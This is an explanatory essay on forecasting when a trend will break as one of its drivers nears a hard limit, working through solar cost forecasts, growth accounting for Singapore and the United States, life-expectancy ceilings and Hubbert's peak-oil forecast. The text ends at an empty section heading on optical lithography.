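# Forecasting trend breaks when a known driver approaches a hard bound

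## Trends, drivers and bounds

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of growth will continue. Planners use it for traffic, electricity demand, population, harvests and the price of machinery. It works as long as whatever produced the growth continues to do so. Some trends depend on an input that cannot grow or shrink forever, such as a voltage or a share of the workforce. A forecaster who knows that such an input is close to its limit has reason to expect the trend to change. It is harder to judge how much weight to give that reason, because many trends have continued for decades after people announced their end.

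### The case for extrapolation

Solar power offers the best-documented run of such mistakes. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose energy scenarios are widely used, published a scenario with 197 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2025. The actual figure was 2,383 gigawatts, twelve times as much, according to Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026). Forecasts of cost did no better. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. On average the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many of the models also assumed a "floor cost" below which costs could never go, and real costs repeatedly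 fell below these floors. Forecasters who extended the past trend did much better.

Costs have kept falling since. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that 2025 was the fifteenth year of decline for large solar projects, and the 88% fall works out at about 13% a year. Forecasters may be cautious partly for social reasons. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that much in a decade.

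A single technology could be a lucky choice, and so could a single bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich $1,000 that five metals would not become more expensive over ten years, despite a growing population. Simon won, and Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, estimate that the metals' real price fell by 36%. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet on the same metals over the years 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and by a wide margin. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence that people who expect limits lose, though it is often cited as proof.

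A better test needs many trends and many starting dates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. From each starting year, they extended the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years for up to 20 years, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate their statistical model predicted. Some trends did break, but not sharply or often enough to make the method fail. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

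The test makes extrapolation look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not improved significantly over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. In their error formula, part of the error comes from yearly shocks that accumulate, and part from misjudging the growth rate at the start. The misjudged growth rate is the larger part once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

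### When the input must stop

The economist Herbert Stein coined the rule "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop" in the 1980s, in an argument about the balance-of-payments deficit. Stein (1997) explained that he was replying to people who thought the government must act to stop anything unsustainable. Forecasters have since used the rule as a warning against extrapolating trends indefinitely.

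The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave an example in the early 1960s. He plotted the number of scientific journals founded since about 1700 and found that the total grew tenfold every fifty years. Scientists already made up about 2% of the American labour force, according to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books. That share could double five times, to 64%, but a sixth doubling would take it past 100%. Price wrote that another two tenfold increases would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). He could reach this conclusion without a theory of discovery because the number of scientists cannot exceed the number of people.

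Farmer and Lafond measured how well extrapolation works on average across 53 technologies, most of which, in most years, were presumably far from any limit that mattered. Their result is a sound starting point when a forecaster knows nothing else about a trend, but it does not give the odds for a trend whose main input has nearly run out, because the average leaves out that information.

Stein's rule is sometimes misapplied. *If something can't go on forever . . . it will* lists claims of unsustainability that were wrong, including one heard in Australia in 1991 that the country could not keep running a current-account deficit of 4% of GDP. The deficits continued. An economy's size in money terms also has no maximum, since prices can always rise. The rule is useful only when someone can identify what will run out and state its limit.

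### Definitions

A trend is a pattern of growth or decline that persists despite year-to-year fluctuations. Its growth rate is the yearly change as a fraction of the starting value, so a savings account that turns £100 into £103 in a year grows at 3%. On an ordinary chart, steady growth makes an ever steeper curve. On a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it makes a straight line, and any change in the growth rate appears as a bend. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) explains the straight line in Price's graph of journals this way.

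A driver of a quantity is an input whose growth accounts for a measurable part of that quantity's growth. If a shop sells more each year partly because it stays open longer, opening hours are a driver of its sales. A hard bound is a value that a driver cannot pass. It may be physical, meaning that it follows from a law of nature. For example, an electric kettle cannot put more energy into the water than it draws from the socket. It may also be definitional, meaning that it follows from what the quantity means. For example, no shop can open for more than 24 hours a day.

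A soft limit depends on current technology, cost or practice, so it can change. The number of tables in a restaurant limits its trade only until the owner rents the room next door. Gambhir (2021) makes a similar distinction for energy technologies, where either a materials bottleneck or a fundamental limit on efficiency could stop costs from falling. Suppliers can open new mines, but no solar panel can produce more energy than it receives from sunlight. Upper limits of either kind are called ceilings, and lower limits are called floors.

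A trend break is a lasting change in a growth rate. For example, a salary has a trend break if it rises by 4% a year until a change of job and by 1% a year afterwards. A single year without a rise is a temporary deviation.

### A noisy year, a slowdown and a break

A temporary deviation and a trend break can look identical on a chart that ends today. The table shows a hypothetical quantity that had been growing by 10% a year. It lists the growth rate in each of six years and the final level if the quantity started at 100.

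| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy year, loss made up | 10% | 10% | 2% | 19% | 10% | 10% | 177 |
| Noisy year, loss kept | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 164 |
| Gradual slowdown | 10% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 147 |
| Break | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 131 |

At the end of year 3, the data are identical for the noisy year and the break. Growth is faster in the gradual slowdown at that point, but by year 6 it has fallen to the same rate as in the break.

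The older way to model a cost trend writes the logarithm of the cost in year t as y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t), where μ is the yearly growth and e(t) is that year's noise. A bad year has no effect on later years in this model, because the next value goes back to the old line. Farmer and Lafond instead used y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t), where each year starts from the previous year's value, so a shock permanently changes the level but not the growth rate μ. Their model forecast better, especially over short horizons, so a forecaster should usually extend the trend from the latest value and not expect past shocks to reverse. Both models keep μ constant, so neither includes a trend break, which is a change in μ.

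The noisier a series is, the longer it takes to tell a trend break from ordinary variation. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of the price of solar modules falls by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. At those values, the price will fail to fall in about one year out of four even if the trend has not changed, and it takes about nine years of data for the average fall to be two standard errors from zero. For transistors, the average fall is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.24. A year without a fall should then occur only about once in fifty years, so even one would be reason to suspect a break.

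Waiting for more data also has a drawback, because forecasters can miss an upward break. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress in AI since 2024 would last. Todd often settled on a forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend held, and by September 2026 AI systems reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the same test at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

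Forecasters who know what drives a trend can recognize a break sooner. In a noisy series, one flat year is weak evidence of a break while every input is still growing, but much stronger evidence if the main driver has just reached a hard bound, because the forecaster already had a reason to expect it.

### A bound on an input is not a bound on the outcome

Price expected the growth of science to slow, and thought that the slowing might already have begun. But Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, describe "explosive" growth in research that continued for decades past the point where Price had expected limits. Price's arithmetic was still right, since scientists cannot outnumber people. But the number of published papers is the number of people, times the share of them who do research, times the papers each researcher writes.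 The bound applies only to the share, which was still far from its limit at 2%, and the other two factors were free to grow.

Likewise, the shop that already opens 24 hours a day cannot extend its hours, but it can add tills, stock more goods or open a second branch. Substitution occurs when another input takes over from one that has stopped growing, so that the total slows less than it otherwise would, or does not slow at all. This happened with computer chips in the 2000s, when clock speeds stalled but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

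Sometimes nothing replaces an input that nears its limit, and the trend in the outcome breaks too. Solar power may yet provide an example. Way and colleagues forecast its cost with Wright's law, an empirical rule by which cost falls by a fixed proportion each time cumulative production doubles. Solar energy supply has grown by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, but this cannot last, because solar panels cannot supply more than all the energy people use. In their fastest scenario, growth drops to 2% a year once renewables dominate. Cumulative production then takes decades to double instead of a couple of years, and cost falls much more slowly. Way and colleagues defend extrapolation against the energy models, but they also forecast that this limit will end the steep decline. They do not assume any floor under the cost.

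An outcome can also have its own bound. The share of homes with a refrigerator cannot exceed 100%, however many refrigerators factories make, and no substitute input can raise that limit.

### Four questions for the historical cases

Chip clock speeds, world population, crop yields and energy use each depended on an input with a real or supposed limit. In hindsight, the outcome in each case can easily be made to look obvious or unforeseeable. Asking the same four questions about every case helps avoid this distortion.

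1. Did anyone know of the bound beforehand? What counts is a statement from before the break that names the driver and gives a value for its limit. A general remark that growth cannot last for ever is true of nearly everything and could not have changed a forecast.

2. Did the forecasters whose numbers people relied on build it in? A limit may be common knowledge among engineers and still be missing from the official projection. Forecasters may also keep an assumption after the data have turned against it, a habit known as assumption drag. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on (2020)* complains of this in the projections of the US Department of Transportation, and treats the repetition as a worse fault than the original error.

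3. How wrong were they about the date and the size of the break? These are separate errors, one in years and the other in percentage points of growth. The date is often the harder of the two. A remark attributed to Stein, which WIST's *Quotations by* records, has it that economists are good at saying that something cannot go on and much worse at saying when it will stop. A forecaster who is right about the bound and twenty years early may do as much damage as one who ignored it.

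4. What, if anything, replaced the driver? The answer decides whether the break in the input became a break in the outcome. It also matters whether the replacement was already visible when the forecast was made, since a forecaster can hardly be blamed for missing a substitute that did not yet exist.

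## How much a total slows when one input stops growing

When a total is the product of its inputs, its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. For example, if the population grows by 1% a year, the share of people in research by 3% and papers per researcher by 1%, the number of scientific papers grows by about 5% a year. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to about 2%. Growth accounting, which splits the growth of a total into the contributions of its inputs, applies the same reasoning when a 1% rise in an input raises the total by less than 1%.

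### Growth accounting

Suppose that a total Y depends on its inputs as Y = X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … The power a₁ is the percentage by which Y rises when X₁ alone rises by 1%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and subtracting last year's sum from this year's gives

g(Y) = a₁g(X₁) + a₂g(X₂) + …

where g is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. A change of 0.01 in the logarithm is one log point, which for small changes is almost the same as 1%. When X₁ stops growing, its term becomes zero, and the growth of Y falls by exactly a₁g(X₁) as long as the other inputs grow as before.

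Suppose a shop's sales are proportional to its opening hours to the power of 0.4 times its number of tills to the power of 0.6. If hours grow by 5% a year and tills by 3%, sales grow by 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8%. As soon as the shop is open 24 hours a day, sales growth drops to 1.8%.

Economists usually model a whole economy's output as Y = A × K^α × N^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, roads) and N is the number of workers. *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman, 1994) explains that they weight each input by what it earns, so an hour of work paid $15 counts for 15. If capital receives a third of national income, α is about one third. The remaining factor, A, is total factor productivity. Nobody measures it directly. Its growth is the output growth that the measured inputs leave unexplained, so every mistake in measuring capital or labour ends up in it.

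### Years until the bound

A driver that now stands at x and grows at rate g reaches a bound L after T years, where x × e^(gT) = L. Solving for T gives

T = ln(L/x) / g

A driver growing at a continuous annual rate g reaches its bound in ln(bound / current level) / g years. A shop that opens for 16 hours a day and lengthens its day by 5% a year would reach 24 hours in ln(24/16) / 0.05 = 0.405 / 0.05 = 8.1 years. The formula also works for a driver falling towards a floor, because the numerator and g are then both negative.

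T is the longest time the present pace can continue. The break often comes sooner, because drivers tend to slow before they reach the bound. A forecaster who is unsure of g or of the effective limit can give only a range of dates. The total growth the driver can still add is the room left multiplied by the power, and it does not depend on the date. In the shop, longer hours can raise sales by another 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.162 in logs, or about 18%, whether the owner takes eight years or thirty to extend them.

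### Singapore's employed share

Krugman's essay appeared when many Western writers expected East Asia to overtake the West. Between 1966 and 1990, Singapore's economy grew by 8.5% a year and its income per person by 6.6%, while the employed share of its population nearly doubled, from 27% to 51%. That share "cannot double again", as Krugman observed, because 102% of Singaporeans would need to have jobs.

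The formula shows how long this rise could continue. The employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51% over 24 years, an increase of ln(51/27) = 0.636, or 2.65 log points a year. From its 1990 level, the share could rise by at most ln(100/51) = 0.673, which would take 25 years at that pace and require everyone to work, including infants and pensioners. If the practical limit was two thirds of the population, the share would reach it in only ten years.

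The numbers come from Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), which compiled accounts for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, partly from thousands of pages of unpublished census tables. Singapore's government supplied data but disagreed with all of the conclusions. The employed share of the population rose in all four economies as birth rates fell and more women took jobs. That accounted for 2.6 percentage points of yearly growth in income per person in Singapore and 1.0 to 1.3 points in the other three. Singapore's output grew 6.6% a year per person but only 4.0% per worker.

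If output per worker kept growing at 4.0%, Singapore's growth in income per person would fall by 2.6 points when the share of its population in work stopped rising. This assumes that each new worker had come with as much capital as existing workers had, and that investment would slow along with the supply of new workers. If capital per person instead kept growing at the same rate, the loss would be 2.6 points times labour's exponent in the production function. With an exponent of one half, roughly labour's share of income in Singapore, that is 1.3 points. The end of this one driver would therefore cut growth in income per person by between a fifth and two fifths, depending on how capital responds.

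Other drivers were also running out. In 1966 more than half of Singapore's workers had no formal schooling, and by 1990 two thirds had a secondary education. Investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%, and Krugman thought a further rise to 70% "would be ridiculous". The amount of capital has no hard bound, but each addition raises output by less. In Krugman's example, each worker has $10,000 of equipment, produces $10,000 a year and invests 20% of it at a 40% return, so output grows by 8% a year. Once equipment per worker has doubled, output per worker is $14,000 and the return has dropped to 25–30%, so the same investment rate gives growth of only 5–6%.

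Krugman concluded that Singapore was unlikely to repeat its past growth rates, and cited the Soviet Union as a precedent. In the 1950s some Western writers extrapolated Soviet growth and expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one by the early 1970s. Economists who did the growth accounts found that more workers, more schooling and more capital explained nearly all of the growth, and they predicted a slowdown long before it was obvious. But Japan's growth also slowed, from 8.9% a year in 1963–73 to 3.7% in 1973–92, although by Krugman's own account its earlier growth had included large gains in efficiency. A slowdown in Singapore would therefore not prove that slower input growth had caused it.

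### Objections to the accounts, and what happened next

Young's most disputed finding was that Singapore had almost no growth in total factor productivity. Young had earlier found that productivity contributed substantially to growth in Hong Kong but hardly at all in Singapore. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, objected that such results depend heavily on assumptions. Nobody had good data on the capital stock before 1960, so researchers had to guess its initial size and how quickly it wore out. Using conventional assumptions, Sarel found that productivity grew by an average of 3.1% a year across the four economies in 1975–90. Raising the exponent on capital from one third to 0.45 cut this to 2.2%, and changing the period as well cut it to 1.0%. Singapore's figure was the lowest of the four but still well above the world average.

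A second objection was that the return on capital should have fallen steeply if Singapore had simply accumulated capital, but the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh found that it had not. In *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, Fernald and Neiman (2010) traced the conflict between his finding and Young's to subsidies and monopoly profits, which made the observed cost of capital a poor guide to what capital earned. After allowing for both, they found slightly negative technology growth in Singapore, close to Young's result. Firms that the government favoured had increased output by nearly 10% a year while their technology got worse.

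This dispute is about A, which nobody observes, but the bound applies to the employed share, which a census can count. Sarel accepted that the rise in Singapore's employed share had been exceptional and could not continue indefinitely. The forecast that Singapore would lose this source of growth was therefore much safer than the claim that nothing else could sustain its growth.

Growth stayed fast until the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and output then grew by about 5.5% a year in the 2000s, compared with 8.5% in Young's period. Subtracting the 2.65 points contributed by the rising employed share from 8.5 gives about 5.9, which is close, though partly by luck, since population growth and investment changed too. Faster productivity growth has not made up for the lost driver. *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for Singapore*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal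 Reserve Bank of St. Louis, sets 2021 at 1. Productivity was 1.03 in 1964 and 1.21 in 1970, so it was lower in 2021 than in either year. The series favours Young's reading, though it depends on capital estimates like those Sarel questioned.

### Schooling and research in the United States

A forecaster might doubt that Singapore's growth would last simply because it was unusually fast. US growth has no such warning sign, since income per person has grown by a little under 2% a year since 1870, close to a straight line on a log scale. Jones (2002) argued in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that even this steady growth came largely from drivers that are bounded by definition.

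Schooling is the simpler of the two main inputs. Americans' average schooling rose by about four years between 1950 and 1993. Studies of wages suggest that each extra year makes a worker about 7% more productive, so the rise added roughly 28% to output per worker, or 0.63 percentage points a year to its growth.

In Jones's model, long-run growth comes from new ideas, which everyone can use at once. The stock of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power of around 0.3, and the number of researchers is the number of workers times the share who do research. In the five largest rich economies, that share grew by 3.6% a year. Multiplying this rate by the fitted power of 0.27 gives 0.97 percentage points of annual growth.

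*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended these accounts to 2007 with a different measure of workers' skills. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) used rounder numbers and added two more drivers, the employed share of the population and the gain from putting people and capital to better use. Part of that gain came from employers discriminating less against women and Black Americans. The table gives the contributions in percentage points a year, for output per hour worked in the first two columns and output per person in the third.

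| Source of growth | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and skills | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Rising employed share | not included | not included | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and capital | not included | not included | 0.3 |
| Growing population | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Capital and other | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
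| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, and falling birth rates cast doubt even on that. Schooling is limited by the length of a life, the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%, and gains from better use of people and capital end once that use is perfect. Without growth from these three drivers, growth in living standards would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%. The split among the drivers is rough, because Jones assumed the exponent on research in the 2021 version and describes the figure for better use of people and capital as pencilled in.

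Schooling, one of the two largest drivers, rose from about 7 years for people born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s, and has since levelled off. It stopped far short of its definitional bound, a whole lifetime, so a forecaster who waited for that bound would have missed the break. The other driver is research, which less than 1% of workers do by the official definition. If that share started at 1% and grew 3.6% a year, it would take more than 125 years to reach 100%. Jones did not expect this bound to matter soon.

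Growth also need not drop as soon as the research share stops rising, because the stock of ideas takes time to catch up with the number of researchers. The delay depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If productivity growth starts at 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, Jones calculates that it would take 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate, using an estimate typical of the whole economy. Using the estimate for computer chips, it would take about 200 years. The rule that Y loses an input's term at once therefore holds for inputs used directly in production, such as workers, but not for inputs that build up a stock.

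Some economists reject the research part. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, point out that American productivity growth has held steady since the early 1950s, although the growth of research input fell to a third of its earlier rate. They favour theories in which spending a constant share of resources on research is enough to sustain growth, so a share that levels off would not slow growth. Jones replies that ideas have become harder to find nearly everywhere anyone has looked. For example, keeping up the pace of progress in chips took 18 times as much research effort by the early 2010s as in the early 1970s. The dispute affects between 0.7 and 1.2 of the 2 points, but not the part that comes from schooling.

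Other inputs could also keep growth from slowing by replacing the one that stops growing. In the 19th century a rising investment rate drove much of American growth. Growth did not slow when that rise ended, because increases in schooling and research replaced it. Jones suggests that researchers in China and India, women (still less than 12% of American inventors in 2016), or machines that do research could play a similar role.

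### When the powers are not fixed

The product formula treats each power as a constant. Young's accounts were more flexible because they weighted each input by its share of income, averaged over the two dates being compared. A forecaster does not know future income shares and usually keeps the latest weights. That is a strong assumption when one input stops growing and the others continue, because the mix of inputs moves further from anything in the past data. The slowdown depends on how well the other inputs can replace the one that stopped. A delivery firm with a fixed number of drivers gains little from its hundredth van, but a house with a gas boiler and an electric heater stays warm if either one can do more.

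Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity formula. For two inputs X and Z,

Y = [aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input takes the place of the other. Below 1 they are complements, like vans and drivers, and far above 1 they are close substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes the product of powers used so far. Growth is still a weighted sum, g(Y) = s × g(X) + (1−s) × g(Z), but the weight s = aX^ρ / [aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ] now changes as the inputs diverge.

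Suppose that X and Z start equal, have equal weights, and both grow by 5% a year until X reaches its bound. Z then keeps growing at the same rate. The table gives the growth of Y in log points and its level after 50 years, taking Y as 1 when X stops growing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth just after X stops | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Level after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
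| 0.5 (complements) | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| 1 (fixed powers) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 5.0 |
| 5 (close substitutes) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 6.0 |

The initial slowdown is the same in every row, so growth accounting is accurate for the first few years whatever the elasticity. The results diverge over decades. With complements, the weight on X rises towards 1 and growth in the total slows to that of X, which is zero. In the first row, Y can never exceed 2 however large Z becomes, so with complements a hard bound on an input becomes a hard bound on the outcome. With close substitutes, growth climbs back towards 5%, but Y stays below the level it would have reached if X had kept growing, which is 12.2 after 50 years.

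Jones explains why a century of automation did not speed up American growth by treating tasks as complements. As machines took over some tasks, spending shifted to the tasks that remained, so growth came to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Whether researchers and computing power are also complements affects how much AI progress can come from adding computing power alone.

The elasticity is hard to learn in advance, because all four rows would have produced identical data while X and Z were growing together, with Y rising by 5% a year. The best clue is how an input's share of costs changes as it becomes scarce relative to the other. If its share rises, the two are complements, and if its share falls, they are substitutes. This clue can mislead. In Singapore, labour's share of income held steady or rose while capital per worker rose sharply, which suggests complements.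 But when Fernald and Neiman separated out monopoly profits, they found that labour's share of production costs had fallen in most of the four East Asian economies, which suggests substitutes.

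## Real limits and mistaken limits

The formula for the years until a bound is reached gives an answer for any bound a forecaster enters, including one that does not exist. Before using a claimed limit, the forecaster needs to know whether it comes from a law of nature, a definition or current practice.

A real limit is a hard bound on a driver only if it applies to every way of supplying that driver. A ferry that holds 200 people and makes six crossings a day cannot carry more than 1,200 people a day, but a second ferry or a bridge would let more people cross.

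Life expectancy, American oil production, the cost of solar power and the size of chip features have all passed limits that experts announced.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy usually means the average age at death if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could ever reach and concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) points out that women in New Zealand, for which Dublin had no data, had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

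Later ceilings were little better. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues put the limit on life expectancy at age 50 at 35 more years, unless medicine learned to control ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel collected the ceilings that experts had published between 1928 and 1990, and found that life expectancy somewhere had exceeded them an average of five years after publication. The highest female life expectancy of any country rose along an almost straight line, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan, a gain of 0.243 years per year.

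None of these ceilings came from a law or a definition. Dublin made the calculation "in the light of present knowledge", and Olshansky's limit depended on the absence of a breakthrough. Government forecasters made similar assumptions. In 1997 Japan officially forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years in 2050, for men and women together. News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women* gives 87.33 years for women and 81.35 for men in 2025, an average of 84.3, which is already above the 2050 forecast.

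Oeppen and Vaupel advised forecasters to extend the straight line, which would take record life expectancy to 100 years by about 2060. That forecast is failing too. The line implied about 91 years for women by 2025, but Japanese women have gained only about 0.1 years per year since 2000. The pandemic cannot fully explain the shortfall, because gains had slowed before it began. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a 2024 study in which Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight longest-lived countries, the United States and Hong Kong. Gains slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. Olshansky sees this as vindicating his 1990 view that life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85 years. But the slowdown does not prove that there is a ceiling, and Japanese women's life expectancy is already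 above 85.

A better explanation for much of the slowdown is that one driver, falling death rates among young children, has nearly reached a hard bound. A death rate cannot fall below zero, and few young children in rich countries now die. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied how long people born in a given year actually live, rather than the usual measure of life expectancy. In the leading country among 23 rich ones, this rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods put the gain at only 0.22 to 0.29 years. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from children under five. Falling death rates in that age group had added 0.24 years to each new cohort's life expectancy, but later added only 0.07.

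Some of the six methods would have underestimated the life expectancy of earlier generations, so the slowdown may turn out smaller than forecast. However, 70% of the Swiss slowdown came from deaths before age 20, which statisticians have already counted for every cohort in the study. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future fall in death rates at all ages, Swiss life expectancy still rose by only 0.32 years per cohort, compared with 0.52 for earlier cohorts.

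The linear rise in life expectancy had already continued through one change of driver. Before 1950, most of the gain came from lower death rates among the young. Afterwards, most of it came from people over 65 living longer. In Japan, the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old woman rose from 13 years in 1950 to 22 years by about 2000. This shift kept overall life expectancy rising but made further gains depend on progress at older ages.

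Nobody has shown that older ages have a hard bound of their own. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. In the tenth of regions with the lowest life expectancy, women's yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 94 days in the 1990s to 39 in the 2010s, while in the top tenth it fell from 60 days to 44. If people were nearing a biological limit, gains should have slowed first in the regions with the longest lives. The slowdown was closely associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* also found slower progress against heart disease and cancer after 2011. These are soft limits, since some regions do much better than others with the same medical knowledge.

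### Hubbert and peak oil

The amount of oil in the ground is a physical bound, because new oil forms far too slowly to matter. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert used this bound to forecast American oil production. Production starts at zero and must return to zero when the oil runs out, and the area under the curve equals all the oil ever extracted. Hubbert put the American total at 150 billion barrels, of which producers had already extracted a little over 50 billion. Output was still rising and old fields decline slowly, so the remaining oil would fit under the curve only if production peaked at about 1965.

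He then asked what would happen if the total were 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, but it delayed the peak only to about 1970. Extra oil delays the peak only briefly when output is growing quickly. Americans took 80 years to extract the first half of the oil they had produced by 1955, and 16 years to extract the second half.

American oil output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year. Hubbert's higher curve had the date right but the peak somewhat low, at 3 billion barrels according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) reports that output fell to 1.8 billion barrels by 2008. Oil companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks open rock too dense for oil to flow through, and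 by 2018 output had passed the old peak. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA, gives a record of 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, or about 5 billion barrels over the year.

Hubbert's total was a soft limit on a physical stock because it included only oil that companies could extract "by present techniques", about a third of the oil underground. He expected better recovery to slow the decline after the peak without moving the peak much. He also listed about 1,000 billion barrels in American "oil shale", a rock that yields oil only when heated and is not the source of today's shale boom.

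Hubbert's own paper included an example of oil production peaking twice, in Illinois. Output there rose after 1905 and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, which can locate oil-bearing structures under the state's glacial deposits, and output climbed to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Deming argues that because Hubbert accepted that production could peak more than once, he had no grounds for drawing a single peak for the whole country.

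That criticism is fair for a 60-year forecast but too harsh for a 20-year one. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival estimates from the 1960s, many by the US Geological Survey, of roughly 400 to 1,000 billion barrels. Producers had extracted only 239 billion by 2021, so the high estimates may yet prove correct, but a planner who relied on them in the 1960s would have expected decades of further growth. Hubbert correctly forecast the date of the peak and the direction of production for the 38 years after it.

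Forecasts of a world peak did much worse. Hubbert predicted a peak in about 2000. In 1977 President Carter said that world production could keep rising for another six or eight years, and in 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected a peak soon after 2000. World output instead grew from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Total recoverable oil was far more uncertain for the world than for the United States, where companies had been drilling for almost a century. In 1956 Hubbert raised a Middle East estimate that was only a few years old from 155 to 375 billion barrels, and called the new figure a "rough order-of-magnitude" one. Estimates that can more than double in a few years are too uncertain to date a peak. Hubbert later tried to infer the total from the production curve, but that method had its own errors.

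### Solar costs and solar efficiency

Modellers set the floor costs for solar power in energy models by judging how cheap panels and their installation could become. No law of physics sets a minimum price, and Way and colleagues found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. Population forecasters made a similar judgement when they assumed that birth rates would settle near the replacement level of about two children per woman.

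Solar cell efficiency does have a physical limit. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated how much of the energy in sunlight a cell can convert into electricity if it has a single junction, the boundary between semiconductor layers where the current arises. A semiconductor absorbs only light particles above a certain energy, called its band gap. Weaker particles pass through, and stronger ones lose their excess energy as heat. Lowering the band gap lets a cell absorb more light but wastes more energy as heat, so even at the best band gap, a single-junction cell in ordinary sunlight cannot convert more than about 33.7%. The best such cells have reached about 29%.

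Engineers have built solar cells that exceed the 33.7% efficiency limit by stacking two materials with different band gaps, so that each absorbs the light it converts best. The limit still applies to each junction, but not to solar cells in general.

The hard bound on solar panel efficiency does not justify a floor on cost, because cheaper manufacturing and installation can continue to lower costs after efficiency stops improving. Raising a panel's efficiency from 22% to the 33.7% limit would cut its cost per watt by 35%, assuming the same cost per square metre. At the 15% annual decline of the 2010s, cost per watt would fall that much in less than three years.

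### The end of optical lithography

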